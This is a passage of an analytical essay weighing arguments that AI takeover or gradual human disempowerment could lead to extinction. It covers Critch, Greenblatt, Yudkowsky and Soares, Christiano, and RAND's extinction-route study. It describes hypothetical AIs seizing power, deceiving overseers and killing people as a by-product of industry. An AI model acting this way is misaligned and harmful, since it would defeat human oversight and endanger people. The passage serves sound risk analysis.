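Governments likewise need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and even a dictator needs police who will follow orders. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on oil or similar revenue and so depend less on taxing their citizens. Their governments can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite and pay less attention to everyone else. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and AIs did the policing, every state could become like this. Culture has also had a safeguard, since an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AIs could keep such an ideology going without human followers.

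Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would depend on a government that no longer needed them. Companies would also use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and countries that held back from AI would fall behind those that didn't. They think any institution people might use to fix another would be under the same pressure.

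The oil states are a useful comparison, but they are less frightening than the argument suggests. Citizens of Qatar and Kuwait have limited power over their rulers, yet they are among the richest people in the world. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, and may even get richer, while they decide less and less. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AIs outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or because markets stop maintaining the supply chains people rely on. Only absolute disempowerment could plausibly end in extinction, and the argument from lost bargaining power supports only the relative kind.

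The philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that the people in these scenarios put up too little resistance. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he observes that all the feedback loops in Kulveit's account make matters worse. He thinks that in reality people would see what was coming, argue about what it meant and organise against it, perhaps well before the most advanced AI arrived. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that a technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

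Jedlička's objection to the idea that people would slide quietly into irrelevance is strong. But resistance works best while people still have leverage, because a strike hurts only an employer who needs workers. Opposition might also be divided early on. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AIs before they compete with AIs acting alone, and the people on those teams would have something to gain. Jedlička's objection is also mainly a reason to expect that people won't give up control. If nobody tried to limit AI, the resistance he describes wouldn't exist.

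### An economy that can do without people

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes a more explicit route from competition to extinction, through several versions of a story about a "production web". Companies that don't adopt AI managers fall behind those that do. Heavily automated companies in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing begin trading with each other until together they can make everything they need without human help. They sell people wonderful things at very low prices, which makes it hard to take them to court for doing harm. By the time everyone agrees there is a problem, the companies are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies then use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until nobody can survive.

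Critch argues that the details of the scenario hardly matter if competition keeps pushing in the same direction. AIs might replace managers or engineers first, and banks might or might not keep up. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person gets distracted, the others carry on and that person catches up. Fixing one company or one AI would therefore not be enough.

Critch returned to the subject in 2024 in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, which divides the economy in two. The machine economy consists of the industries needed to make and maintain machines, such as mining, manufacturing and freight. The human economy consists of industries that serve people but not machines, such as health care, farming and education. Once the machine economy can sustain itself, it can grow while the human economy shrinks. Critch put the chance of extinction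 by this route at 50%, on top of a 35% chance of extinction from losing control of one of the first AGI systems. He thought the last people would most likely die between 2040 and 2050. He based these figures on his own judgement after years in the field, not on a model.

It isn't obvious why the companies' shareholders would let this happen, since they need breathable air too. An AI manager that really served them would foresee a food shortage and buy farmland. One possible explanation is that no company can protect the atmosphere by itself, and each board, afraid of its rivals, tells its AI to move faster and consult less. Such failures are familiar, but people sometimes avoid them. In 1987, governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

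Critch answers that some people wouldn't mind. He expects between 1% and 10% of humanity to tolerate the process willingly and to gain power by doing so, until they die too. He bases this partly on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, some of whom told him that AI should replace humanity. In the LessWrong discussion of the essay, one reader objected that most economic and political power belongs to people who would strongly oppose extinction, so the difficulty would be convincing them that it was coming. Another asked how industries that serve people could keep the law on their side without the power to enforce it. Critch replied that they couldn't, and that people must keep some economic or political power over machines to survive.

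The cost of keeping people alive also matters. Suppose AIs that look after people grow their wealth by 29.7% a year and AIs that don't grow theirs by 30%. If both groups start with the same wealth, the second is only about 10% richer after 40 years and needs about 2,000 years to own 99% of their combined wealth. Economic competition would therefore kill people very slowly if keeping them alive cost little. It could work much faster if protecting people meant restricting industry across the whole planet, or if a small lead were enough to win a war.

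### Falling behind without becoming poorer

Here is a simple example of how people could lose nearly all their economic influence. AIs begin with 1% of the world's resources, measured as wealth, and people have the other 99%. The AIs' wealth grows 30% a year and people's grows 3%. After *t* years, the AIs' share is

1.30^*t* / (1.30^*t* + 99 × 1.03^*t*).

If total wealth starts at 100, the numbers are as follows.

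| Year | AIs' wealth | People's wealth | AIs' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| 10 | 14 | 133 | 9% |
| 20 | 190 | 179 | 52% |
| 30 | 2,620 | 240 | 92% |
| 40 | 36,119 | 323 | 99% |

For the first ten years or so, AIs still look like a minor part of the economy. After about 39 and a half years, the shares have reversed, and humanity, which once owned nearly everything, owns 1% of the total. But people's wealth has grown every year and has more than tripled by the end, so nobody has to go hungry as a result of the reversal.

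For this to lead to extinction, something else has to go wrong. One possibility is a conflict over things in fixed supply, such as land. The amount of land stays about the same while total wealth grows 364-fold. If land prices rise as fast as total wealth, people's money buys less than 1% as much land at the end as at the start. Energy is less limited because AIs could build more power plants, though the heat that industry gives off would eventually limit growth this fast.

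But people already own the land. Rising prices make landowners richer, and a farmer can refuse to sell or can live very well on the price of one field, so landowners would survive. Billions of other people own nothing valuable and have to buy their food and pay rent. They could starve in a very rich world if nobody shared with them.

For everyone to die, the landowners would also have to lose the use of their land. Courts might stop enforcing their rights, AIs might take the land by force, or pollution might ruin it even though they still legally owned it. The growth rates wouldn't cause any of this, but they would make it harder for people to prevent. After 40 years, the AIs in the example could spend a hundred times as much as people on lawyers, lobbying or weapons.

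### Comparative advantage and ownership

Many economists would expect people to keep earning wages even if AIs were better at everything. The reason is comparative advantage, a principle usually credited to David Ricardo (1817). Suppose that in a day an AI can write 100 reports or cook 100 meals, and a person can write one report or cook 10 meals. The AI gives up one report for each meal it cooks, while the person gives up only a tenth of a report. If the person cooks 10 meals and trades them to the AI for five reports, both are better off. The person gets five reports instead of one, and the AI gives up five reports for the meals instead of the 10 it would have given up by cooking them itself.

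The principle is correct, but it doesn't guarantee a wage that anyone can live on. In the example, the person's work is useful because the AI's time is limited, but developers can make more copies of an AI. If another copy costs $5 a day to run and cooks 100 meals a day, the cooking is worth five cents a meal, and a person who cooks 10 meals a day earns 50 cents. That might be enough to live on if AI had made food and housing almost free, but not if AIs had bid up the price of land.

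Horses went through something like this. The United States had about 25 million horses and mules around 1920 and about 3 million by 1960. Horses could still pull ploughs, and a farmer would have preferred them to a tractor at a low enough price, but that price was often lower than the cost of feeding them.

Wages might also rise for years before falling. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model an economy in which AI gradually automates more complex tasks. In their model, wages stay high as long as labour is scarce relative to capital. Drawing on this work, Kulveit and colleagues describe a scenario in which wages grow at first, then collapse before machines can do everything. If that is right, good wages today are weak evidence of what wages will be after full automation.

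People, unlike horses, can own capital. Amadori and colleagues report that adherents of the replacement doctrine think humans will remain in the economy as owners of capital and as consumers, even if AI does nearly all the work. This is a better reply than comparative advantage because it doesn't depend on anyone wanting human labour. It also shows that the 40-year example assumes AIs own their wealth, perhaps because the law has given them that right, or control it so completely that the human owners make no difference. If people own the AIs and keep control of their wealth, the 30% growth belongs to people, and the human and AI shares never reverse.

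*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal proposal about liability for AI agents, similarly argues that the returns from automation have to go somewhere and that people will still be able to vote and regulate AI.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that owners and voters could keep their power once they were no longer needed for anything else. Managers often know more about a company than its shareholders do, and an AI manager could know so much more that shareholders would approve whatever it suggested. Voters would face a government that no longer needed their taxes or feared their protests. Property rights depend on courts and police, so whoever controls those institutions also controls property.

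These are good reasons to doubt that ownership would protect people forever, but the protection would take some time to fail. AIs trading with each other would probably have reason to keep property and contracts secure, and taking everything from one class of owners might make the others less sure of their own property. A society that had given up control of AI would be in a much weaker position, because regulation is a form of control and people would have to hope that the AIs followed rules nobody could enforce.

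### What history suggests

The most common comparison is with gorillas. Hendrycks says that gorillas and tigers depend entirely on us for their survival, although they are much stronger than we are. There are roughly 300,000 gorillas and more than 8 billion people. Few people have anything against gorillas, but gorilla numbers are falling because people hunt them and clear their forests, and because of diseases such as Ebola. Mountain gorillas, however, have increased from about 600 in the late 1980s to over 1,000 because governments protect them and tourists pay to see them.

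Many large animals disappeared after people reached new continents. North America lost about 70% of its genera of large mammals, and South America lost more than 80%. Africa, where large mammals had evolved alongside people, lost only about 20%. Scientists still disagree about how much of this a changing climate caused. If hunting was the main cause, small groups of people with stone weapons wiped out whole genera without meaning to. These animals bred slowly, so hunters could wipe them out by killing a few more each year than were born.

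Neanderthals are a closer comparison because they were intelligent and made tools. They died out about 40,000 years ago, after sharing Europe with modern humans for perhaps a few thousand years. But there were never many of them, and researchers disagree about whether competition, climate or inbreeding contributed most to their extinction. Neanderthals also left descendants by interbreeding with modern humans, which people couldn't do with AIs. Most people outside Africa get about 2% of their DNA from Neanderthals.

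Some modern human populations have collapsed without dying out. The Indigenous population of the Americas may have fallen from around 60 million in 1492 to 6 million by 1600, though estimates vary widely. Disease caused most of the deaths, and war and forced labour caused many others. Tens of millions of Indigenous people live in the Americas today. Kulveit and colleagues cite Indigenous cultures in North America as an example of relative disempowerment, because these cultures are in some ways more vibrant than ever but have little influence over the states around them. In Tasmania, British colonists and their diseases reduced an Aboriginal population of several thousand to a few dozen in government custody by 1847. Others survived outside custody, and their descendants live in Tasmania today.

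Other animals have become far more numerous because of humans. There are more than 20 billion chickens and about 1.5 billion cattle, although the last aurochs, the wild ancestor of cattle, died in Poland in 1627. Rats and pigeons thrive in cities without people intending it. Mammals as a whole are a fairer sample than a list of famous extinctions, and fewer than 2% of the roughly 6,000 mammal species have died out since 1500, though about a quarter are now threatened. But a species can survive while its members live miserably, as many chickens do, and people breed chickens only because they are useful.

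The English landed aristocracy shows that a class can stop running a country without being destroyed. It lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution, even though it began with most of the advantages, but some of its families are still very rich. Kulveit and colleagues cite the same example to argue that owning capital won't keep people in charge.

The Cherokee fared worse than the aristocrats. They had treaties with the United States and a written constitution, and in 1832 the Supreme Court upheld their rights against the state of Georgia. Six years later the army forced them off their land, and about 4,000 of some 16,000 people died. Georgia's settlers wanted the land, and nobody with enough power was willing to enforce the court's decision. The aristocrats' new rivals, by contrast, belonged to the same society as they did, used the same courts and could make fortunes without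 taking anyone's estate.

These cases make it quite believable that people would lose power to more capable AIs, even AIs that bore them no ill will. They provide much less clear evidence about extinction. The weaker side did best when it was useful to the stronger side, when someone powerful cared about it, or when the two sides wanted different things, and worst when it had something the stronger side wanted and no way to defend it.

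AIs also differ from any earlier newcomer in two large ways. People are building AIs and can choose which ones to build and on what terms, whereas gorillas had no say in what humans would be like. This should make our prospects much better than the gorillas', but only if people actually make those choices. The second difference is less comforting, because machines would not need to keep the places they took fit for human life. Human conquerors did, since they needed air, water and crops themselves, and so some of the people they conquered could go on living there.

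## Reasoning about whether AIs in power would let people live

An AI with complete power over people might still leave them alive. The argument for extinction therefore also needs steps 4 and 5, that what the AI did next would be incompatible with human life and that nothing would lead it to spare us. Nobody has a real case to study, so the debate has mostly been about how much an AI would have to give up to spare us and whether it would have any reason to do so.

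### What an AI that didn't care would do

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares says he thinks an AI that was completely indifferent to people would kill us, because plants and animals contain energy that it could burn to expand faster, and because it might surround the Sun with solar collectors (a "Dyson sphere") and leave the Earth to freeze. He adds that people might build a second superintelligence, which could be a serious rival even if people were not, and that killing everyone might be easier than watching everyone. In the comments, the researcher Carl Shulman disputed that killing would be easier, arguing that a superintelligence could easily provide several AI guards for each person.

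A common objection is that space is full of energy and raw materials, so the AI could mine asteroids instead of Earth. Soares replies that it could do both, because an indifferent AI would take anything worth the effort, however much there was elsewhere.

Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* estimates that an AI would give up about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light if it left a gap in its Dyson sphere for Earth. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, and Arnault won't send a stranger $77 just because he can afford it. People couldn't trade for the sunlight either, because a superintelligence could produce more with it than they could. For the same reason, comparative advantage didn't save horses when machines replaced them.

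Some readers thought Arnault was a poor example, since he has given about $100 million to charity and would probably pay $77 to save a harmless alien species. Yudkowsky answered that his point was narrower. Arnault could spend $77 on anything he wanted, but whether he does depends almost entirely on what he wants and very little on the size of his fortune. That seems right as a reply to people who expect the size of the solar system alone to keep us safe. But it also means that if an AI had even a slight wish to keep us, it could matter a great deal how few resources that would take. Yudkowsky himself calculates that eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, a tiny fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

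His argument also assumes that some AI would want all that energy. He expects this because a company whose AI was content with one solar panel would build a more ambitious one to make more money. A lazy AI might even build a successor that wasn't lazy. If nobody controlled AI, one such ambitious system could be enough, unless other AIs stopped it.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models economic growth with an AI that is indifferent to people. The AI devotes all energy and materials to some good that people don't need, and the probability of human survival falls to zero even though the AI isn't hostile. This result follows directly from the assumption that the AI gives human survival no weight, which people dispute.

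### Greenblatt's estimate

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt agrees that a wholly indifferent AI with complete power would kill everyone. He finds it implausible, though, that everyone would almost certainly die after a takeover, because the AIs might care slightly about people or gain something by sparing them. He guesses that a takeover by misaligned AIs would have about a 25% chance of causing human extinction and would, in expectation, kill about half of the people alive at the time.

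Greenblatt considers three ways in which people might die. In the first, the AIs kill them in order to win or to stay in power. This is more likely if the AIs are fairly weak, because human resistance is a greater threat to a weak AI. Failed takeover attempts could also kill many people. But an AI might find human allies useful for a while, and Greenblatt notes that human coups often kill few people. Several readers didn't find this reassuring, because the leader of a coup usually wants a population to rule and an AI might not.

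People could also die as a by-product of industry. AIs that expanded their factories and power plants as fast as possible might boil the oceans with waste heat or break down the biosphere for materials. Such deaths make up the largest part of Greenblatt's estimate.

Finally, an AI might actively want to kill people or do something equally bad to them, such as rewriting their minds without consent. Training data contains a lot about people, so an AI could end up with strange preferences about them. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely, partly because an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on goals less specific than what happens to the humans now alive.

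Greenblatt is relatively optimistic about industry because the AIs would have to give up so little to keep people alive. They could expand at full speed until they were able to build shelters, pause while they moved everyone in, and then carry on. He thinks this would probably delay them by less than a month and very likely by less than a year. Delay matters to an ambitious AI because galaxies are slowly moving out of reach as the universe expands. But this happens over billions of years, so the AI would lose something like a billionth of everything it could ever use by waiting a year, and about a tenth of that by waiting a month. It would give up more by leaving the Earth's environment intact, though he still thinks probably less than a billionth. Keeping people only as digital copies of their minds might mean giving up a trillionth.

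A billionth of the world economy is now about $100,000 a year. An AI would need only a very weak motive to devote a share that small to keeping people alive. But it might devote no more than that, and people could end up living in a shelter on a planet with no oceans.

Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that such a motive wouldn't be enough. The chance that the motive exists and is enough is then

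0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68,

or roughly 70%. He raises this slightly because he sees perhaps a 30% chance of a much stronger motive, worth over a thousandth of the AIs' resources, and because some AIs might not want to expand quickly. That leaves about a 25% chance that industry kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

He adds a 4% chance of extinction because AIs want to kill people, and a 5% chance from the takeover itself if industry hasn't already killed everyone. The three add up to 24%, which he rounds to 25%. (Treating each as a risk only to people who survived the others gives between 22% and 23%, a difference that hardly matters with inputs this rough.) If people avoid extinction, he expects about 35% of them to die anyway, so expected deaths come to

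0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51,

or about half of humanity.

Greenblatt's definition of extinction is slightly unusual. He counts deaths within 300 years of the takeover, and he counts people as alive if they have agreed to live on as digital copies, so he wouldn't call it extinction if such copies survived but no living *Homo sapiens* did. He does count a person as dead if an AI has changed their mind beyond recognition against their will. His 25% could therefore be too high or too low as an estimate of the chance that every human body dies.

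All these figures assume that a takeover has happened, so they don't depend much on whether people tried to prevent it. If nobody tried, the takeover might well kill fewer people, since the AIs would face less resistance. But deaths from the takeover account for only 5 of the 24 points, and industry would be just as dangerous whether people had given up control or lost a war.

### Whether AIs would care even slightly

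Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had already made a similar argument in a comment on Soares's essay. He thought an AI takeover had about a 50% chance of causing billions of deaths, and complained that Soares hadn't explained why the chance was more like 50% than 1%. He estimated that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people would spend more than that on protecting the environment, treating fictional characters well, or respecting gods they don't believe in. Christiano thought AIs would probably have messy preferences too, and that there were many ways for them to care a little about the civilisation that made them. He could imagine an argument that lowered the chance of their caring to 50%, but not to 10%.

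He still thought mass death was as likely as not, because an AI might have other reasons to kill. He thought the most likely reason was a conflict between powerful AIs in which each had to expand quickly or seize people's property to survive. Weaker AIs might carry out threats against people during a takeover, and others might have goals incompatible with our survival, such as turning the Earth into a giant data centre. He thought an AI was less likely to kill us purely out of indifference than for any of these reasons.

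Christiano has since become more worried about takeover. When he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, he wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that he expects people to permanently lose control of superintelligence if they build it without better alignment, and that "most people could die" if that happens. This is compatible with his older view that many people might survive.

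Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI is unlikely to care about us even slightly. In *Transcript*, a question-and-answer session for the podcast Bankless, Yudkowsky agreed that an AI would let us live if it cared about us even by "a very tiny fraction". But he thought that getting it to care a tiny bit was as hard as getting it to care completely, just as somebody has to write all of Windows 11 even for a computer that runs it only occasionally.

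*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from the online resources for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that there are many wrong ways for an AI to care. An AI might grant everybody's wishes until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might edit people to suit its tastes, as people might edit parasites out of nature. It might count all animals equally and build a paradise for nematodes, or hold society to the values of the 2020s forever.

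This argument is persuasive that uncontrolled AI wouldn't give people a wonderful future. It is less persuasive about extinction, because people would still be alive in some of these examples, and survival is much easier to achieve than flourishing. Soares partly answered this objection in his exchange with Christiano, saying that an AI that liked something about humans might replace us with an improved imitation, which he would count as killing us. But he also said that he wasn't arguing with high confidence against a small future for humanity in an alien zoo or on a spare asteroid.

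One reader of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* objected that an AI could care slightly about people without spending even a small share of its resources on them. Someone who would pay $5 for a peach and five cents for an apple buys only peaches, rather than making 1% of their fruit apples. A billionth of the reachable universe might be a whole galaxy, and an AI that mildly preferred to have humans around might prefer the galaxy.

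Greenblatt replied that he means a different kind of caring. Even people with fairly utilitarian views probably wouldn't kill everyone on a planet to gain another galaxy, because they think it matters that somebody already lives there. He expects training to give AIs a little of this attitude by default, even if developers work on alignment only as much as is good for business. The objection does show that an AI wouldn't necessarily spare people just because doing so would take few resources. It would have to value their survival more than anything else it could do with those resources, and nobody knows how a superintelligence would weigh these options.

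Greenblatt also thinks other beings might reward an AI for keeping us alive. It could meet aliens who cared about us. It might bargain with beings it would never meet, if it believed they could predict its behaviour and would reward AIs that spared their makers. Philosophers call this acausal trade. Or the AI might suspect it was in a simulation whose creators wanted to see how it treated people.

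This argument seems to assume a lot about aliens. Soares has said that one version of the idea looks like "mumbojumbo" to him, though he finds it plausible that an AI would store our brain states and sell them. Another participant in the discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* compared the argument to Pascal's wager with several gods who want different things. Some buyers might want humanity to carry on freely, but others might prefer frozen copies of us or an attractive zoo. Greenblatt thought it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted something nearly as bad for us as death.

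In the same discussion he put the chance that AIs would care enough for their own reasons at 35%, and the chance that trade would give them enough reason at 75%, provided that they took such trade seriously and nobody offered more for something else. If the two were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.65 × 0.25, or 84%, almost the same as his original 85%. But he accepts that they are related. Without trade, which depends on beings that nobody has ever observed, the chance drops to 35%, less than half the combined figure.

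Most of the gap between the optimists and the pessimists comes from their estimates of how likely AIs are to care slightly about people. Greenblatt put the chance at 85%, but a reader who shared many of his intuitions couldn't put it above 10% to 15%. The reader gave only about 1% to AIs caring because of their training, since he thought that alignment good enough to produce real concern for people would also have prevented the takeover. Replacing Greenblatt's 85% with 15%, and keeping his other figures, lowers the chance that a small motive exists and is enough from 68% to 12%.

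Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, expects more deaths than Greenblatt does, for a different reason. He thinks AI will probably kill either very few people or nearly everyone. He argues that people who saw the oceans starting to boil would fight, and the AI would then either lose or exterminate them to end the threat. Hospitals, armies and power grids keep deaths down until they fail, and then deaths rise very quickly. He compares this with fatal airliner accidents, about half of which kill everybody on board. He also doubts that a rogue AI would calmly compare its options by how many galaxies it would give up under each, since present AIs that defy people often seem confused or malicious.

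Levin gives a 29% chance to extinction or a tiny remnant kept as if in a zoo. He gives an 8% chance that between 1% and 99% of people die, and a 63% chance that fewer than 1% do. He expects about 89% of people to die if AIs take over, which makes sense if he counts the first two outcomes as takeovers and the third as no takeover. The chance of extinction or a tiny remnant after a takeover would then be 29 in 37, or 78%. His argument is strongest if people fight back. If they had given up control and AIs already ran the armies and power grids, there might be little resistance for the AIs to crush, although people about to die would presumably try to stop them.

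### When a small motive wouldn't be enough

Greenblatt lists several cases in which an AI could want to keep people alive and still let them die. In one, the AI is impatient. Suppose it valued everything 5% less for each year it had to wait, as many human investors do. If keeping people alive delayed it by a month, it would lose about 0.4% of what it wanted. That is some four million times more than a billionth, so keeping people alive would no longer be a negligible sacrifice.

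Greenblatt points out that an impatient AI would also be less interested in taking over and more interested in making a deal with people, because much of the reward from a takeover would come late. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models a greedy, misaligned superintelligence that decides whether to trade with people or steal from them. In this model, even if people can't escape, an AI that is patient enough takes only part of what they make, because ruined people would produce less for it to take later. This protects people only while they make something the AI wants, so it doesn't help much if the AI could gain more by using their land and sunlight itself.

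A race between AIs is more worrying. Suppose each AI's industry doubles every month. An AI with no rivals loses almost nothing in the long run if it stops for a month to build shelters, but an AI with a rival ends the month with half its rival's industry, and might lose everything for the sake of a very small preference. The AIs could avoid this by agreeing to pause together, and they would have good reason to, since the group would lose so little. But each would need a way to check that the others had really stopped. A world in which nobody controlled AI would probably have many competing AIs, because anyone could release one, so this danger would be greater there than in Greenblatt's general case.

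An AI that cared slightly about keeping humans alive might also never act on that preference. A billionth of a $100,000 income is a hundredth of a cent, which is too little for anyone to bother running an errand. Greenblatt admits that people and organisations are very bad at pursuing such minor aims, but he thinks it unlikely that a superintelligence would be. It could devote a billionth of its attention to humans and still think about them more carefully than any government ever has. But it would have to do so early, before its factories had made the Earth uninhabitable.

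A small motive to keep people alive would do little to prevent deaths from the other two causes. An AI that needed to kill people to win wouldn't risk defeat for something it barely cared about, and an AI that wanted people dead would have a stronger motive to kill them.

### What the numbers are worth

These numbers are personal judgements, not calculations from past cases or from a tested model of how AIs behave. Greenblatt describes his post as "pretty low-effort notes" on a very speculative topic, and his estimates have changed over time. In the comments on Soares's essay, he once gave a 50% chance that AIs would kill more than 99% of people after a takeover, and a two-thirds chance that they would then kill everyone, which makes extinction about 33% likely. He later lowered the 50% to 20%. After publishing his 2025 analysis, he became more pessimistic about industry, putting the chance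 that it would kill more than half of humanity at 35% and the chance of something like extinction at 25%. Replacing his original 15% with that 25% makes the total again about a third.

His breakdown is still more useful than a single guess, because readers can see which assumption they reject and change it. Someone who thinks trade with aliens is absurd, for example, can leave it out. But it can't show that 85% is a better starting point than 15%. Both are guesses about the psychology of minds that don't exist yet, and the arguments for them support a wide range of answers. Near-certainty is hard to defend in either direction, though, because an AI has several plausible reasons to spare people and several not to, and even Soares allows for some survivors.

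Greenblatt doesn't think it should matter much in practice whether extinction after a takeover is 10% or 90% likely. Either way, people would have lost their power for good, many would probably have died, and the long-run future would probably be much worse. Anyone who accepts that already has ample reason to prevent a takeover. Christiano agrees that the chance of billions of deaths is unacceptable whether it is 10%, 50% or 90%.

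Shulman put more weight on the difference. He argued that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who ends up with the galaxies, so telling them that death was nearly certain would be misleading if it wasn't. The difference also matters to anyone tempted to accept uncontrolled AI for its benefits, who might knowingly accept a 4% risk of extinction but not a 36% risk. If a takeover were 40% likely, a 10% chance of extinction afterwards would make the overall risk 4%, and a 90% chance would make it 36%.

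## Physical studies of whether every human could die

Even an AI with no wish to spare people might find it hard to kill all of them. More than eight billion people live across every continent and thousands of islands. A catastrophe that killed 99.99% of them would leave more than 800,000 alive. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, writes in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. The Black Death killed perhaps half of Europe's people in the 14th century, and the population recovered within about two hundred years.

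The last survivors would be the hardest to kill. They would have survived for a reason, such as living on a remote island or being immune to a disease, so a method that kills billions of people may be useless against the last ten thousand.

### RAND's three routes

A team of three led by Vermeer published RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. They started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. They did not count the collapse of society as extinction. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, engineered disease or deliberate changes to the climate, and set aside the question of motive.

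The researchers found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. The nine nuclear states have a little over 12,000 warheads, which is too few to hit everyone directly or to contaminate all the world's farmland. Fires started by the explosions would also produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. But this conclusion depends on the size of today's arsenals. The world had about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s, and AIs that ran heavy industry could presumably build more.

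The team concluded that they "cannot rule out the possibility" that disease could kill every human, as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). They thought that engineered diseases could probably kill nearly everyone who caught them, but that isolated communities would cut themselves off and the AI would have to find a way to reach them. By then, most of the people who kept the AI's power stations and data centres running would be dead, so an AI that still needed those people might shut down before it had killed everyone.

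Climate change came closest to disproving the hypothesis. Carbon dioxide alone wouldn't kill everyone, because people could move towards the poles. But industry can make far more powerful greenhouse gases that last for hundreds or thousands of years, and enough of them would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. RAND called this "a true extinction threat", but acknowledged that it was unclear what an AI would contribute. This was the clearest physical route to extinction that RAND found, and people could in principle take it without AI.

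An AI might also use one method against the survivors of another. Or it might cause extinction without killing everyone itself, because a small and scattered population would be much more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

According to RAND, an AI would need four things to succeed by any of these routes:

1. the objective of causing extinction;
2. control of the physical systems that create the threat;
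3. the ability to keep running without human maintainers;
4. the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough that they didn't stop it.

Giving up control would make the second, access to physical systems, much easier to get, because people would be connecting AIs to factories and power grids without limiting what they did there. The third, operating without human maintenance, would follow once robots could do that work. The fourth, deceiving people, might hardly be necessary if nobody was trying to stop the AI. In any case, RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* lists deception among the warning signs that researchers have already found in advanced models.

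RAND concluded that none of its three scenarios could lead to extinction by accident, so extinction would have to be the objective. For the climate scenario, part of its reasoning was that nobody could make enough greenhouse gas without deliberately hiding the production from human observers. This is a good argument if the observers would step in. If they had given up trying to control AI, there would be no need to hide anything, and a large industry might release such gases out of indifference.

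The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, replied to RAND in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, arguing that an AI wouldn't have to kill everyone to take power. When German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam in 1940, the Netherlands surrendered, although it had nine million people and the bombing had killed only about one in 8,000 of them. An AI that had won in this way could then cause extinction by any means and at any pace. The history of the occupation supports part of this, since the Germans murdered about three quarters of the country's Jews, which they could not have done without first controlling the country. But most Dutch people survived the war, because the occupiers didn't want to kill them. The reply is right that RAND's results are no reason to expect people to stay in charge, but an AI in full control would still need a reason to kill everyone.

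The Observatory also complained that RAND had no grounds for assuming that a superintelligence would keep to three methods people had already thought of. One reader answered that the Observatory should have described a fourth. RAND's failure to find a workable plan is weak evidence about a much cleverer planner, but no one can check an undescribed plan for bottlenecks.

### From a failure to an extinction

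Sienicki and Sienicki start from the initial failure and work forwards. In their typical chain, something goes wrong with an AI or how people use it, with serious effects in the real world. The effects spread, attempts to stop them fail, and civilisation suffers a catastrophe. Then whatever might have kept people alive or helped them recover fails too. The stages can overlap, and some disasters would skip a few.

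Each step from losing control of AI to human extinction needs its own evidence. If one AI model ran the power grids of 50 countries and the same fault shut them all down, that would show how a single mistake could do enormous damage. It wouldn't explain why people who had never had electricity would die, or why nobody could repair the grids.

Sienicki and Sienicki name six barriers that would have to fail: technical alignment, evaluation, containment, governance, intervention, and preservation or recovery. Without control over AI, nobody would maintain the middle four. Survival would depend on how well developers had aligned the AIs before control ended, and on how well people could protect themselves or recover afterwards. Vermeer's recommendations, which include fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most powerful greenhouse gases and better monitoring for pandemics, would strengthen the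 last barrier, but only while governments could still enforce them.

The same paper describes a "capability–control gap", which it writes as

*G*(*t*) = *C*_AI(*t*) − *C*_control(*t*).

The first term is the ability of AI systems to do things with serious consequences at time *t*. The second is the ability of developers, governments and technical safeguards to evaluate, monitor, restrict and interrupt those systems. If nobody is trying to control AI, the second term is close to zero and the gap between the two grows as fast as the AIs' capabilities.

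Sienicki and Sienicki warn against treating this gap as a measure of danger. The two terms have no common unit, so the subtraction is only shorthand. The gap can grow harmlessly while there is still a good margin of safety, or shrink and still be too wide. Even a very large gap wouldn't show what the AIs would do with their freedom.

They also decline to estimate how likely extinction is. Their formula, like the takeover formula given earlier, multiplies the chance of a catastrophe by the chance that it then leads to a permanent disaster. But they put no numbers in it, because many of the scenarios rely on capabilities that no AI has demonstrated or on conditions that may never arise. Leaving out numbers is easier to defend than Greenblatt's percentages, but it is much less useful to anyone deciding whether to accept the risk.

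Safety engineers have better-tested methods, but for simpler systems. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) adapt one of these methods in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. It treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when every part works as intended. Their worked example is an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chat messages. They say it is an open question whether the method would work for superintelligence, and that there can be no evidence on this yet.

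### Heat from industry

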